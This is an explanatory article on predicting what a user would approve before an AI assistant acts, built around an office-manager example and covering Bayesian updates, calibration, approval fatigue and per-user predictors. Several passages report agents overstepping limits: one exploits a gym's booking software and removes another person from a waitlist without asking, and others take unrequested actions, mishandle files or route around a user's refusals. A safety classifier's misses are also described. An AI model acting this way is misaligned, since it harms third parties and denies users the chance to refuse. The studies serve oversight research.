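# Predicting what a user would approve: learning from feedback and corrections, calibration, and the danger of a confident mistake

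## What it means to predict a user's approval

Approval prediction means estimating whether a particular user would approve a particular action before a software assistant takes it on her behalf. The assistant bases the estimate on what she has approved, refused and changed. If the estimate is high enough, the assistant goes ahead. Otherwise, it asks her or doesn't take the action. The component that produces the estimate is called the approval predictor. It outputs a probability, such as a 0.9 probability that this user would approve this purchase.

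In a hypothetical case, an office manager has an assistant that buys supplies and answers routine mail. So far she has approved 170 of its proposed purchases and refused 30. For each one, the assistant has the item, price, supplier, date and her answer, but she rarely types a reason.

### Approval, preference and correction

An approval is the user's yes to a particular action, given before or after the assistant carries it out. A preference is what the user wants on reflection. The manager's record consists of her approvals and refusals, which sometimes reflect her preferences poorly.

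Suppose the assistant sends her a dozen requests before lunch, and the ninth is for forty boxes of printer paper when she normally buys four. She taps yes without reading it. She has approved an order she doesn't want, and the entry looks exactly like the other 169. Approval also depends on what the request displays. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), participants approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests under a conventional prompt but 39 of 120 when they saw a chronological log.

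A user can also pay attention when approving something and still change their mind later. The manager reads a proposal for a year's contract with a cheaper coffee supplier, checks the price and approves. That evening she remembers promising the staff that they would keep the old roast. She would have said no if she had thought about it for ten more minutes.

A correction is any response that changes what the assistant did or proposed. It may be an edit, a reversal such as cancelling an order, or an instruction about the future. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats the difference between a draft and the user's edited version as a training signal, alongside plain instructions such as "Don't do this again". But a predictor can easily read too much into an edit. Suppose the assistant drafts a reply to a supplier with the wrong delivery date and a promise to pay within 14 days,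 when the firm pays in 30. The manager fixes the date, misses the payment term and sends the email. If the predictor counts everything she left alone as approved, it learns the wrong payment term along with the right date.

"She would approve" can mean that she would tap yes if the request appeared on her phone now, or that she would judge the action good after thinking it over. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, a note on agent design, uses the second meaning. Its agent picks the action that the human operator would most consider good "upon reflection". The manager's assistant only has data on her taps. A predictor trained on taps may become excellent at forecasting them, but treating those forecasts as predictions of what she wants relies on an assumption that somebody has to check separately.

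### From proposal to update

Every decision follows the same cycle. The assistant proposes an action, such as ordering a $90 pack of toner from the usual supplier. The predictor compares the proposal with the record and returns a probability of approval, here 0.97. The assistant then either acts or asks. At 0.97, it orders the toner and adds a line to the manager's daily summary. It then watches for her response, and this time she doesn't reply. Finally, the predictor updates according to how much evidence her silence provides.

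For a $600 standing desk, the predictor returns 0.55, so the assistant asks the manager. She refuses and adds "not before the new budget year". Her answer about this desk is clear, but the instruction must cover more than this desk, and she hasn't said how much more.

The choice between acting and asking also determines what the assistant can learn. It gets an answer when it asks, but after acting it gets feedback only if the manager notices and bothers to object. When it holds back because it expects a refusal, it usually gets no feedback, so it can stay wrong about that kind of purchase for a long time.

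*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a simple way for an assistant to decide whether to act or ask. The assistant takes routine, reversible actions and logs them. For riskier actions, it notifies the user and gives her a short time to cancel. For the riskiest, it waits for her explicit decision. She can set the boundaries between these levels herself, or the assistant can learn them from her behaviour, which makes them a crude predictor of her approval. For example, if she always approves web searches, the assistant stops asking about them.

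### Errors and confidence

A false approval is a prediction that the user would approve an action she would refuse. A false refusal is the reverse. The two errors seldom do equal harm. A false refusal on a toner order leaves the manager with an empty printer and an irritated colleague, while a false approval on a letter to a supplier means the letter is sent and can't be taken back.

A single accuracy figure does not show this. On the manager's record, a predictor that always answered yes would have been right 170 times out of 200, or 85%. All 30 of its errors would have been false approvals, and it would have been useless to her, because she needs it to pick out the purchases she would refuse.

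Confidence is the probability that the predictor assigns to its prediction. If it puts the chance of approval at 10%, it is predicting a refusal with 90% confidence. A predictor is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 90% of the predictions it makes with 90% confidence should come true. It is overconfident when its confidence is higher than the share of its predictions that come true. For example, it is overconfident if it is 95% sure that a manager would approve each of forty purchases and the manager would refuse ten of them.

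Good calibration alone does not make a predictor useful. The yes-to-everything predictor could assign 85% confidence to every purchase and match this record perfectly without distinguishing one purchase from another. But errors in confidence still matter, because the assistant uses its confidence to decide whether to ask the manager. If it wrongly predicts approval at 55% confidence, it asks and the manager corrects it, whereas at 97% it places the order without asking.

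### Reward models and safety classifiers

Two other kinds of software also judge what an AI system does, and it is easy to confuse them with an approval predictor.

Developers of language models commonly train a reward model on ratings from many people, often choices between two answers, and then use its scores to train the language model. The reward model estimates what raters tend to like, which can differ from what a particular user would approve. Raters might well prefer a warm, full reply to a supplier, while an office manager sends two lines with no greeting. Pooling the ratings hides her preference. A developer could instead train a reward model on her feedback alone, but its scores would only rank answers, not yet give the probability that she would approve one.

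A safety classifier applies one policy to everybody. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, has a setting called auto mode in which a classifier, rather than the user, checks risky commands. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier's instructions for interpreting a command are the same for all users, with three slots for what to trust, what to block and what to exempt. Its decisions do depend partly on the user, because it also reads her messages to judge whether she authorised the command, but it does not forecast her answer from her past decisions. Any sensible safety policy would allow an order for forty boxes of paper, whether or not the user wanted them.

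Even so, the classifier makes what are effectively false approvals. In a small sample of 52 real cases where an agent had overstepped, it let 17% through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but then treated something the user had said or approved earlier as consent, although "one approval isn't a pattern".

### Where the idea comes from

Software that learns from one user's reactions predates current assistants. *Learning Interface Agents* (Maes, 1993) describes a program that learned from watching and imitating its user, from her feedback when it took a wrong action, and from hypothetical examples she gave it.

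In 2014 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed approval-directed agents. Such an agent estimates how its human overseer would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano contrasted this with a goal-directed agent, which chooses actions for their outcomes. The overseer of an approval-directed agent only has to judge actions, not write down a correct goal for everything the agent might bring about. Christiano also expected mistakes to do less harm. If the overseer rates carelessly, the agent does careless work, whereas an agent with a wrong goal may work against the person who gave it.

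The proposal has a drawback, which he acknowledged. An approval-directed chess player makes the moves its overseer thinks are good, so it plays no better than the weaker of the two. An overseer may also rate an action highly without understanding it, and an agent that searches for the highest rating may find such actions. This is less of a concern for an assistant that uses the predictor only to check proposals it made for other reasons, as the office assistant does with toner. Filan (2025) interviewed David Lindner of Google DeepMind about a more recent, related training method that optimises each action against a human's judgement of whether it is good.

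Christiano's simplest example is also the closest to office work. He had written a function that chose between two methods for the next step of a calculation. He noted that he could instead have labelled some cases with the method he would pick, trained a model to predict his label, and let the model decide whether to use one method, use the other, or ask him.

Since version 6, Android has asked the user the first time an app wants a type of data, such as location, and has then applied that answer to the app's later requests for the same data. In *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017) measured how often the first answer still held. They gave volunteers a modified Android that asked, about once a day, whether they would have allowed an app to access data it had just accessed. The 131 people who kept the software for more than 20 days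 answered 4,224 of these questions and would have denied 60% of the requests. Android's rule matched their answers about 84% of the time. The researchers then trained a classifier on other users' answers and the new user's own first responses. After twelve prompts, its predictions were 96.8% accurate.

The classifier gave a probability with each prediction, and the system was designed to prompt the user whenever the probability was too low. In one test, the confident predictions, about 90% of the total, were right 96.2% of the time and the rest only 72%, so the prompts would have covered the predictions most likely to be wrong. Wijesekera and colleagues distinguished two kinds of error: a "privacy violation", which is allowing access the user would deny, and a "functionality loss", which is denying access the user would allow. They thought a privacy violation was probably worse, because a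 user can grant access later but cannot take back data an app already has.

The 96.8% is a median, and it somewhat overstates how well the method works because 53% of the participants allowed or denied nearly everything regardless of circumstances, which makes them easy to predict. The others varied their answers with the situation, such as whether the app was visible on the screen. For them, the classifier's error rate was 43% lower than that of Android's rule, but judging by the reported medians, it still got roughly one prediction in five wrong. Saying "no" also had no effect on the phone. Participants didn't lose a working map by refusing, for example, so their answers may be closer to opinions about privacy than to decisions with consequences.

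Earlier researchers had excluded cases in which someone denied a permission and later allowed it. Wijesekera and colleagues kept these cases, arguing that such conflicts occur nearly 50% of the time in real use and that a model of the user has to account for them.

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to AI agents, using about 200 people's answers to hypothetical scenarios. A phone controls access to a short list of known resources, but an agent that books travel or handles taxes encounters kinds of data that nobody listed in advance, so its predictor has to judge requests unlike any in the record.

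### Between asking every time and never asking

Asking a user about everything would be impractical, though it would be the simplest way to respect her wishes. In the 2017 study, apps on each person's phone requested sensitive data roughly once every six seconds. Agents have a milder form of the same problem. Wu and colleagues point out that a single task may need many pieces of a user's data, and that constant interruption defeats the purpose of automating it. Users also stop reading prompts long before they give up on them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans they see, and Anthropic suspects that many of those approvals are reflexes. Asking too many questions therefore degrades the answers a predictor would learn from.

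The Indian Express reported in August 2026 that an Australian man had told his agent to help him move up the waiting list for a gym class. By his account, the agent exploited weaknesses in the gym's software, made reservations weeks before bookings opened and removed a person ahead of him from the list. The agent never asked him to approve these steps, so he had no chance to refuse them. An approval predictor could have helped only if the agent had submitted each step to it separately, with a plain description of how the step would affect the other person.

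## What approvals, refusals, edits and silence tell the assistant

The office manager's approval is evidence that she wants a purchase only if she would have been less likely to approve one she didn't want. If she approves everything, the assistant learns nothing from her approvals. The same test applies to a refusal, an edit, a cancelled order or no reply. For each response, the assistant needs to know how likely that response is if she wants the action on reflection, and how likely it is if she doesn't.

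Bayes' rule turns these into an update. Call an action bad if she wouldn't want it on reflection, and acceptable if she would. The rule is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that the action is bad divided by the probability that it is acceptable, so a 10% chance of being bad is odds of 1 to 9. Then:

new odds = old odds × P(response if bad) / P(response if acceptable)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. If the manager refuses 50% of bad purchases and 5% of acceptable ones, a refusal has a ratio of 10, so it makes the odds that the purchase was bad ten times higher. A response with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

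### Feedback as a noisy choice

One source for the two probabilities is a model of how people choose. The usual model assumes that people tend to pick what they value most but sometimes pick something else:

P(choice) ∝ exp(value / β)

Here β measures the noise. If approving a toner order is worth two units more to the manager than refusing it, she approves 88% of the time with β at 1 and 62% of the time with β at 4. She picks the better option almost every time when β is near zero, and picks almost at random when β is very large.

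In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) applied this model to many kinds of human feedback to robots. (They write exp(β × reward), so their β is the inverse of the one here and a high value means a reliable chooser.) They argued that feedback which doesn't look like a choice usually is one, made from options that nobody listed. For example, someone who switches a robot off could have left it running, so the robot can treat the switch-off as a preference for stopping where it was over carrying on. To interpret any response this way, a designer has to specify the options the person had and what each would have led the robot to do.

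When the manager cancels a toner order, she is choosing between toner arriving and no toner arriving. A refusal is harder to interpret because she may be judging the order against what she expected. Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people rewarded or punished a robot according to how well it did relative to their expectations. Similarly, the manager may refuse a $90 pack of toner because she expected the $70 one, even though she would rather have the $90 pack than an empty printer. An assistant that compares the order with "no toner" would then wrongly conclude that she prefers no toner to the $90 pack.

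The user never states the options they were choosing among, so the designer usually has to guess them. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong guess can worsen the inference about what the user wants, and warn that learning from feedback may do more harm than good if the model of the human is wrong.

### How often people refuse a bad action

The two probabilities can also be measured. In August 2026 Anthropic published data on how people answer permission prompts in Claude Code. Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the data to support making its automatic check the default, so it had an interest in showing that human review works badly.

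Users approve 97% of prompts and reject 39% of plans, but this difference doesn't prove that they approve prompts by reflex. Most ordinary prompts are probably for harmless commands, as Anthropic says, so a careful reader would also approve nearly all of them. Users may also reject a plan to ask for a better one.

A controlled study gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The danger was visible in the text, since Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

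The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had little to lose by approving. People guarding their own files might refuse more often. Anthropic also didn't report how the vendor chose when to make the swap, so the testers who saw the command late may have differed from those who saw it early. Willison (2026), a software developer, wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resisting attacks but accepts that "confirmation fatigue is real".

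To get a likelihood ratio from the 13.6%, we also need to know how often people refuse acceptable actions. The study didn't measure this, so we assume 2%. That is plausible because Claude Code users refuse 3% of all prompts, and if nearly all prompts are harmless, the refusal rate for harmless ones can't be much above 3%. An approval then multiplies the odds that the action was bad by 0.864/0.98, or 0.88, and a refusal multiplies them by 0.136/0.02, or 6.8.

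If one proposal in ten is bad, an approval lowers the chance that this one is bad from 10% to 8.9%, while a refusal raises it to 43%. An approval provides very little evidence whether people refuse 1% or 5% of acceptable actions, since it multiplies the odds that the proposal is bad by between 0.87 and 0.91. The multiplier for a refusal depends much more on that rate, and is 13.6 at 1% and 2.7 at 5%.

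Noise alone can't explain these refusal rates. In the choice model, a person who values refusing more than approving refuses at least half the time, however large β is, because even the noisiest chooser picks each option equally often. Most of the testers must have preferred to approve given what they had taken in, either because they hadn't read the command or because they wanted to get on with the session. A predictor that treats mistaken approvals as random slips therefore has the wrong model. One fix is to add a probability that the user reads the request. If people who read a dangerous command refuse it 90% of the time, about 15% of the testers were reading.

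People seem to do better when prompts are few and plainly worded. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 Americans from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the task required. One group of 34 people, who had to approve or refuse every action, approved 40.3% of the seven unrequested actions and 94.1% of the required ones. If the unrequested actions count as bad, an approval multiplies the odds that an action is bad by 0.43, and a refusal multiplies them by about 10. An approval would therefore lower a 10% chance that an action is bad to 4.5%.

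However, users may want an action that the task didn't require. In this group, 30 of the 34 let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Perhaps most of those 30 were glad of the call. The participants also had none of their own money or data at stake. An approval predictor can start from approval rates like these, but it will need different rates for different kinds of action, and eventually for the particular user.

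### What fifty approvals add up to

Suppose the manager has approved fifty orders of bin liners from the same supplier, and the assistant initially put the chance that the supplier charges more than she would accept on reflection at 10%. Jeon and colleagues combine pieces of feedback by multiplying their probabilities, which is valid if each response depends only on what the user wants and not on her other responses. If each approval multiplies the odds that the price is too high by about 0.88, fifty approvals multiply them by about 0.0018, and the chance falls from 10% to roughly 1 in 5,000.

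That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. Each tester in Anthropic's study saw only one dangerous command, so the 13.6% has two possible explanations. Every tester may have had a 13.6% chance of catching any dangerous command, or 13.6% of testers might catch every one and the rest none. In the second case, the first approval shows that this user probably doesn't read prompts, and later approvals add almost nothing. If everyone also approves acceptable actions, the multiplier stays at 0.864 after one approval or fifty, and the chance that the bin liners cost too much is still 8.8%.

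Real users probably fall somewhere between these two cases, and the assistant can't tell where from approvals alone. The manager's record of approvals shows how often she taps yes, and for which suppliers and amounts. That is enough to predict her next tap, but it is much weaker evidence of whether she would stand by those taps, and it can't show how she would answer about kinds of purchase the assistant has never proposed. The assistant can probably learn more about her preferences from her 30 refusals than from her 170 approvals.

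### Approval fatigue and experience

According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity regard approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as prompts pile up, as a core vulnerability of human oversight.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved by default. One interviewee had worried about permissions until the requests started to look alike: "So after that, I stopped caring". These self-reports probably understate the problem. The researchers conclude that repeated clicks on "allow" shouldn't, by themselves, count as evidence that the user wants the system to make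 the same decision for her in future.

In the same survey, though, 76.6% said they check requests more closely when the agent wants to write or delete something or gain extra privileges. So approving a deletion may carry more information than approving a file read, even if the same tired user approves both.

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tracked what 400 people did, rather than what they reported, when reviewing code changes that AI agents had proposed to public software projects. The data covered 11,429 reviews over about seven months. The reviewers approved 27.9% of the changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of changes written by humans fell over the same period in the same projects, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient overall.

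The agents may have been getting better, in which case the later approvals were justified. Yu and colleagues couldn't rule this out because they had no direct measure of code quality. They lean towards habituation because approvals rose most among the reviewers whose comments fell most, but a reviewer with good reason to trust an agent might also comment less. A late approval is as informative as an early one if the agents improved, but less informative if the reviewers stopped looking. In that second case, a predictor trained on the whole record will learn the reviewers' inattention as a preference for agent-written code.

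Users change how they object as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code let it run with every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises with experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to an Anthropic study reposted in The Greek Courier as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). A user who has turned off approval prompts can't refuse one, so she objects by interrupting. A predictor that learns only from responses to prompts will wrongly infer that she has stopped objecting.

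The assistant causes part of this fatigue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who becomes less reliable with every question, so a system that asks about every action may catch fewer bad ones than a system that asks about five. These results come from a model, not a study of people, but they agree with the drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's data. They also mean that the likelihood ratio for the manager's next answer depends on how many questions the assistant has already asked her that day.

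### Refusals, edits and reversals

Refusals are stronger evidence than approvals, but they don't always show what the user objected to. Salerno and colleagues distinguish refusing one action from ruling out a whole approach. One of their interviewees refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and tried a different approach. He couldn't tell whether the new approach stayed within the limits he had meant to set. The office manager can also refuse by accident, for instance if she dismisses a notification while clearing her screen before a call.

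An edit gives the assistant more detail, because it contains a version that she prefers. How much the assistant should conclude depends on the options it assumes she had. In the supplier email, she corrected the delivery date but missed the wrong payment term. If her only options were the draft and her edited version, the edit shows that she prefers her version, but it isn't evidence about the payment term, which is the same in both. If her options were all the emails she could have written, the edit implies that she prefers her version to every other, including one with the right payment term. The first assumption is safer for users who fix only the worst fault. Editing also takes effort, so she may have left a sentence alone because she disliked it too little to rewrite it, or because she never read it.

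When a user reverses an approval, that is usually strong evidence that she doesn't want the thing, because people seldom take the trouble to cancel something they want. She also tends to know more by then. If she approves an order for forty boxes of paper in the morning and cancels it in the afternoon, the assistant should normally give the cancellation more weight than the approval. But she may also cancel because circumstances have changed. If she cancels sandwiches because the meeting has moved to Thursday, she hasn't changed her mind about the sandwiches, and the assistant shouldn't learn to avoid that caterer.

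Jeon and colleagues point out that people also choose which kind of feedback to give, and they call this a meta-choice. If the manager cancelled the order when she could have cut it from forty boxes to four, she may not want any paper. The inference depends on what the screen offered, and it's much weaker if cancelling took one tap but changing the quantity meant phoning the supplier.

### Standing permissions

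Clicking "always allow" can be a weaker approval than it looks. The user is approving actions she hasn't seen yet, and she may accept some risk because the alternative is often another hour of prompts. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had either used the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. In its earlier article on auto mode, Anthropic noted that many users set up blanket permissions for convenience.

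Poor approval prompts contribute to this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt had shown a command but not what it would do to the files. Asking a user again helps little if she can't tell what she is approving.

People choose more cautiously when they set rules in advance, before any prompts have tired them. Another group in Yan's experiment had 35 people, who chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action before the simulated day began. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and "allow" for only ten. Yet when the agent asked, they approved 133 of 199 unrequested actions. Of the 23 people who had chosen "ask" for private data, 17 then let the agent read private messages it did not need for the task.

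It's hard to say whether the rule or the later approval is closer to what these people wanted. They chose the rule calmly but without a particular case in mind, and they gave the approval with the case in front of them but during a busy day. An assistant that treats "ask" as a mild no will predict too many refusals, and one that learns only from the later responses will miss that they had asked to be consulted.

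### Silence

After the assistant buys toner and lists it in the daily summary, the manager usually says nothing. In Jeon and colleagues' terms, she has chosen to let the purchase stand, but only if she knew about it. Let s be the probability that she sees the entry and o the probability that she objects to a bad purchase once she has seen it. If she never objects to an acceptable purchase, the likelihood ratio for silence (bad purchase versus acceptable purchase) is 1 − s × o.

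With s at 0.3 and o at 0.6, the ratio is 0.82, which makes her silence slightly more informative than an approval in Anthropic's study. These numbers are invented, but the result depends heavily on whether she looked. If it is certain that she opened the summary, s is 1 and the ratio falls to 0.4, so a 10% chance that the purchase was bad drops to 4.3%. If it is certain that she didn't, the ratio is 1 and her silence gives no evidence about the purchase. An assistant that counts every unanswered purchase as approved will therefore be most misled by the silence of users who rarely open its summaries.

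Even when a user looks at the result, she can miss what is wrong with it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Similarly, the manager can overlook a double-charged invoice in her summary for weeks, so her silence is better evidence once the accounts department has had a chance to complain.

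### What to log for each decision

The assistant can't tell these explanations apart if it records only the item, the price and the manager's answer. It also needs to store how the request was worded, which details were on the first screen, and which ones she would have had to scroll or tap to find. It should also store the action it finally took. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites work showing that the action a user approves can differ from the one that is executed. For example, if the supplier substitutes a more expensive brand after the manager says yes, she hasn't approved that brand.

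The log should also record what options she had. A refusal may mean "yes, but fewer" if she could only choose "yes" or "no", but it probably doesn't if she could also change the quantity. The log should also show whether an option was already selected, or whether an order would go ahead unless she stopped it.

The time she took to answer is useful but easy to misread. The assistant should measure it from when she opens the request, because a long delay may only mean that the request sat in a queue. In Yu and colleagues' data, the median time before a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours while the reviewers commented less. A quick answer doesn't prove she was careless, since she may recognise the usual toner at a glance. In interviews with 12 regular AI users, Dissanayake and colleagues found no single behaviour that reliably marked careful oversight. The assistant should therefore also record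 how many requests she had already answered that day. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes tracking how acceptance rates shift with fatigue, which requires that count.

Finally, the assistant should attach any later edit, cancellation or return to the record of the original decision, with the date and whether the goods had arrived. The record of the order for forty boxes of paper would then show that it was the ninth request before lunch, that the quantity was on the second screen, that the only options were "yes" and "no", and that the user approved the order after 0.8 seconds and cancelled it when the delivery van arrived.

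## Predicting approvals from a short history

The office manager's log holds 200 decisions, but any one kind of purchase may appear in it only a few times. Suppose she has approved one request for a software subscription and refused three, and the assistant is about to propose a fifth. Someone building the predictor could fit a statistical model to her record alone, also use the records of similar users, or show her record to a language model and ask it to predict her next answer. They can also combine these methods, for example by giving the language model a prediction based on other users.

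### A model of one user

The usual tool for predicting yes-or-no answers is logistic regression. The builder describes each purchase by a list of features, such as its price, whether the supplier is new and whether it is software. The model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results into a score and turns the score into a probability:

P(approve) = 1 / (1 + exp(−score))

After each answer, every weight moves a little:

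change in weight = step size × (answer − prediction) × feature

The answer is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. If the model gave a software subscription an 80% chance of approval and the manager refuses it, the refusal lowers the weight on "software" by 0.4 at a step size of 0.5. If she had approved it, the weight would have risen by only 0.1, because the prediction was already close to 1. If the supplier was also new, the refusal lowers the weight on "new supplier" by 0.4 too. One refusal can't show which feature she objected to, and a short record often can't either.

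*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) puts a model like this into a coding agent to decide when the agent should check with the developer using it. The model uses 13 features, including the size of a change and how often the developer has refused similar ones. Its weights start from the designers' guesses, so it can make sensible predictions before the developer has answered anything.

Hedwig was tested on invented developers, each with 20 invented decisions. For the cautious developer, the agent asked before six of 11 changes, including all four that a language model judge labelled as needing a check. For the permissive developer, it asked four times, though the judge labelled no changes as needing a check. Some of those checks were deliberate, since Hedwig keeps a few regardless of the developer's past decisions. The test was a single run with no real users.

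The learned weights are harder to interpret. In another exercise with 15 decisions per developer, the weight on risky changes moved towards automatic approval for the cautious developer and towards asking for the permissive one, the opposite of how they behaved. Fifteen decisions were probably too few to separate the effects of 13 overlapping features. If so, the overall predictions may still be reasonable, but a single weight is not reliable evidence about the user.

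A one-user model needs nobody else's data, which makes it attractive for private records. But someone has to choose its features in advance, and it has little data to predict from when the manager first sees a new kind of purchase.

### Borrowing from other users

Suppose other users approve 80% of software subscriptions. The builder can use that figure as the manager's starting record and choose how many decisions it counts for. If it counts for ten, she starts with eight approvals and two refusals. Adding her own one approval and three refusals gives nine approvals out of 14, or 64%. Her own record alone gives one out of four, or 25%.

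The general formula is:

estimate = (m × p + a) / (m + n)

Here p is the approval rate among other users, m is the number of decisions that rate counts for, and the user has approved a of the n requests put to her. The estimate for the manager is 43% with m at 2 and 76% with m at 50. The prediction changes from refusal to approval when m passes about 3.3, so the builder's choice of m determines the prediction, rather than her four answers. With m at 10, she would have to refuse five more subscriptions in a row before the estimate dropped below 50%.

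The builder can estimate m from how much approval rates vary between users. If those rates follow a beta distribution, a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, then m = p(1 − p)/v − 1, where v is the variance of the rates. A standard deviation of 12 percentage points around the 80% average gives an m of about 10. A standard deviation of 30 points gives an m of about 0.8, so the average across other users has less weight than one of the manager's own answers, and the estimate falls to 34%.

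The right weight therefore varies with the kind of request. When Wu and colleagues asked people what data an AI agent could share, nearly everyone gave the same answer about their music listening history, with a standard deviation of 0.125. For account credentials and employment details, the standard deviation was 0.498, close to the maximum of about 0.5 for yes-or-no answers. A predictor can safely rely on other people's answers about music history, but people split almost evenly on credentials and employment details, so their answers are little help in predicting what one user would approve.

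An average over everybody also doesn't account for the chance that the manager resembles some users more than others. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) describes a method for learning which ones. The method starts with equal weights for all earlier users and updates them by Bayes' rule after each answer. Suppose there are only two earlier users, one who approves 90% of subscriptions and one who approves 20%. The first predicted chance that the manager will approve a subscription is the average, 55%. If she refuses, the first user had a 10% chance of refusing and the second had an 80% chance, so their weights become 1/9 and 8/9. The predicted chance that she will approve the next subscription drops to 28%.

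The same method chooses the next question, favouring the one likely to reveal most about which earlier users the new user resembles. Asking about toner doesn't help if both earlier users always buy it. But the weights add up to one even when nobody in the pool is much like her, so the method can give most of the weight to a poor match.

Collaborative filtering predicts a user's decisions from those of other users. It starts with a table in which each row is a user, each column is a request, and each filled cell is a decision. Most cells are empty because few people have answered any given request. The software learns a short list of numbers for each user and each request. It scores a cell by multiplying the user's list and the request's list entry by entry and adding the results. The numbers are chosen so that scores are high where users said yes, and the software then uses them to score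 the empty cells. Film recommendations often work this way. The method needs many users with overlapping histories, and it can't predict decisions on a request that nobody has answered before.

### A language model with the record as examples

A language model can handle a new request because it works from a description of it. In in-context learning, the builder puts the user's past decisions in the prompt, describes the new request and asks for a prediction. This requires no training, and the examples can include reasons, such as the manager's "not before the new budget year". The model's predictions also draw on general knowledge of what people buy and object to, so it is easy to mistake a good guess about people in general for knowledge of the manager.

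Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, tested whether language models use the user's choices in a history or only the material around them. The models were trained to predict which of two responses a user would prefer, given the user's earlier choices in the prompt. The researchers then swapped the chosen and rejected labels in that history. The new history described someone with the opposite tastes, yet only 14% of the initially correct predictions changed.

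The history did affect the models' predictions. On one dataset, including it raised a model's accuracy during training from 48% to 97%, but accuracy on new comparisons was only 53%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models relied on shortcuts, such as the questions a user had asked before. The models were small, with at most about a billion parameters, and the users were simulated, so a large current model might do better. A builder can test a larger model by swapping "approved" and "refused" throughout the manager's log. If the predictions barely change, they don't depend much on her decisions.

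Large language models have a similar weakness when they predict survey answers. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) examined four datasets in which researchers had given models descriptions of real people and asked them to predict those people's answers. In all four, the models scored 1.1 to 2.9 points lower, on 100-point scales, than a rule that predicted the average answer to each question for everybody.

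Ahn and colleagues then looked at how far each person's answers departed from the average. The models' predictions accounted for between 1.8% and 10.8% of the variance in those departures. People weren't just answering at random, since 61% of the variance persisted in a dataset where the same people answered the same questions about four weeks apart. A ridge regression, a simple statistical model that keeps its weights small, did two to three times better than the language model when it used the same personal records and learned from other people's answers to the same question. The language model didn't have those answers, so the comparison wasn't equal, but it shows how much other people's answers can improve predictions.

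Most of the lasting differences concerned particular questions, and only about a tenth of them came from a general tendency to answer high or low. A person's own earlier answer to a question recovered 58% of the question-specific part, while the language model recovered roughly 10%. These results come from surveys, but if purchase approvals work the same way, the manager's answer to last month's toner order predicts her answer to this month's better than a page describing her as thrifty.

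*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) similarly found that many models predicted personality scores with a low average error, even though their predictions for each person stayed close to what they would have predicted for anyone.

### Wu and colleagues' combined predictor

Wu and colleagues joined a language model to collaborative filtering to predict what data people would let an AI agent share. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 systems for setting an agent's permissions and singled this one out for predicting from a limited set of the user's past decisions. (Roesner also worked on the study by Wu and colleagues.)

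The researchers recruited 205 people in the United States and removed two for invalid responses. Participants imagined that they were training a futuristic personal assistant. In each of 20 short scenarios, the assistant had a task, such as retrieving a tax filing, that involved giving certain data to certain tools. For each piece of data, participants could choose "always share", "never share", or answer yes or no for this occasion and be asked again next time.

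The prediction test used only the "always" and "never" answers. After dropping participants who gave such answers in fewer than five scenarios, the researchers had 7,563 lasting decisions from 181 people, of which 5,244 allowed sharing and 2,319 refused it. They split each person's scenarios into five parts and predicted each part from the other four.

For the collaborative filtering, they built a network that linked each user to the requests that user had answered. The software gave every user and request a list of numbers, refined the lists by averaging over neighbours in the network, and scored each possible pairing. They also gave o3-mini, a language model from OpenAI, each user's past decisions, age group, education, gender, and attitudes to AI and privacy. The model returned a prediction and a confidence score. A language model's stated confidence needs to be checked before anyone relies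 on it.

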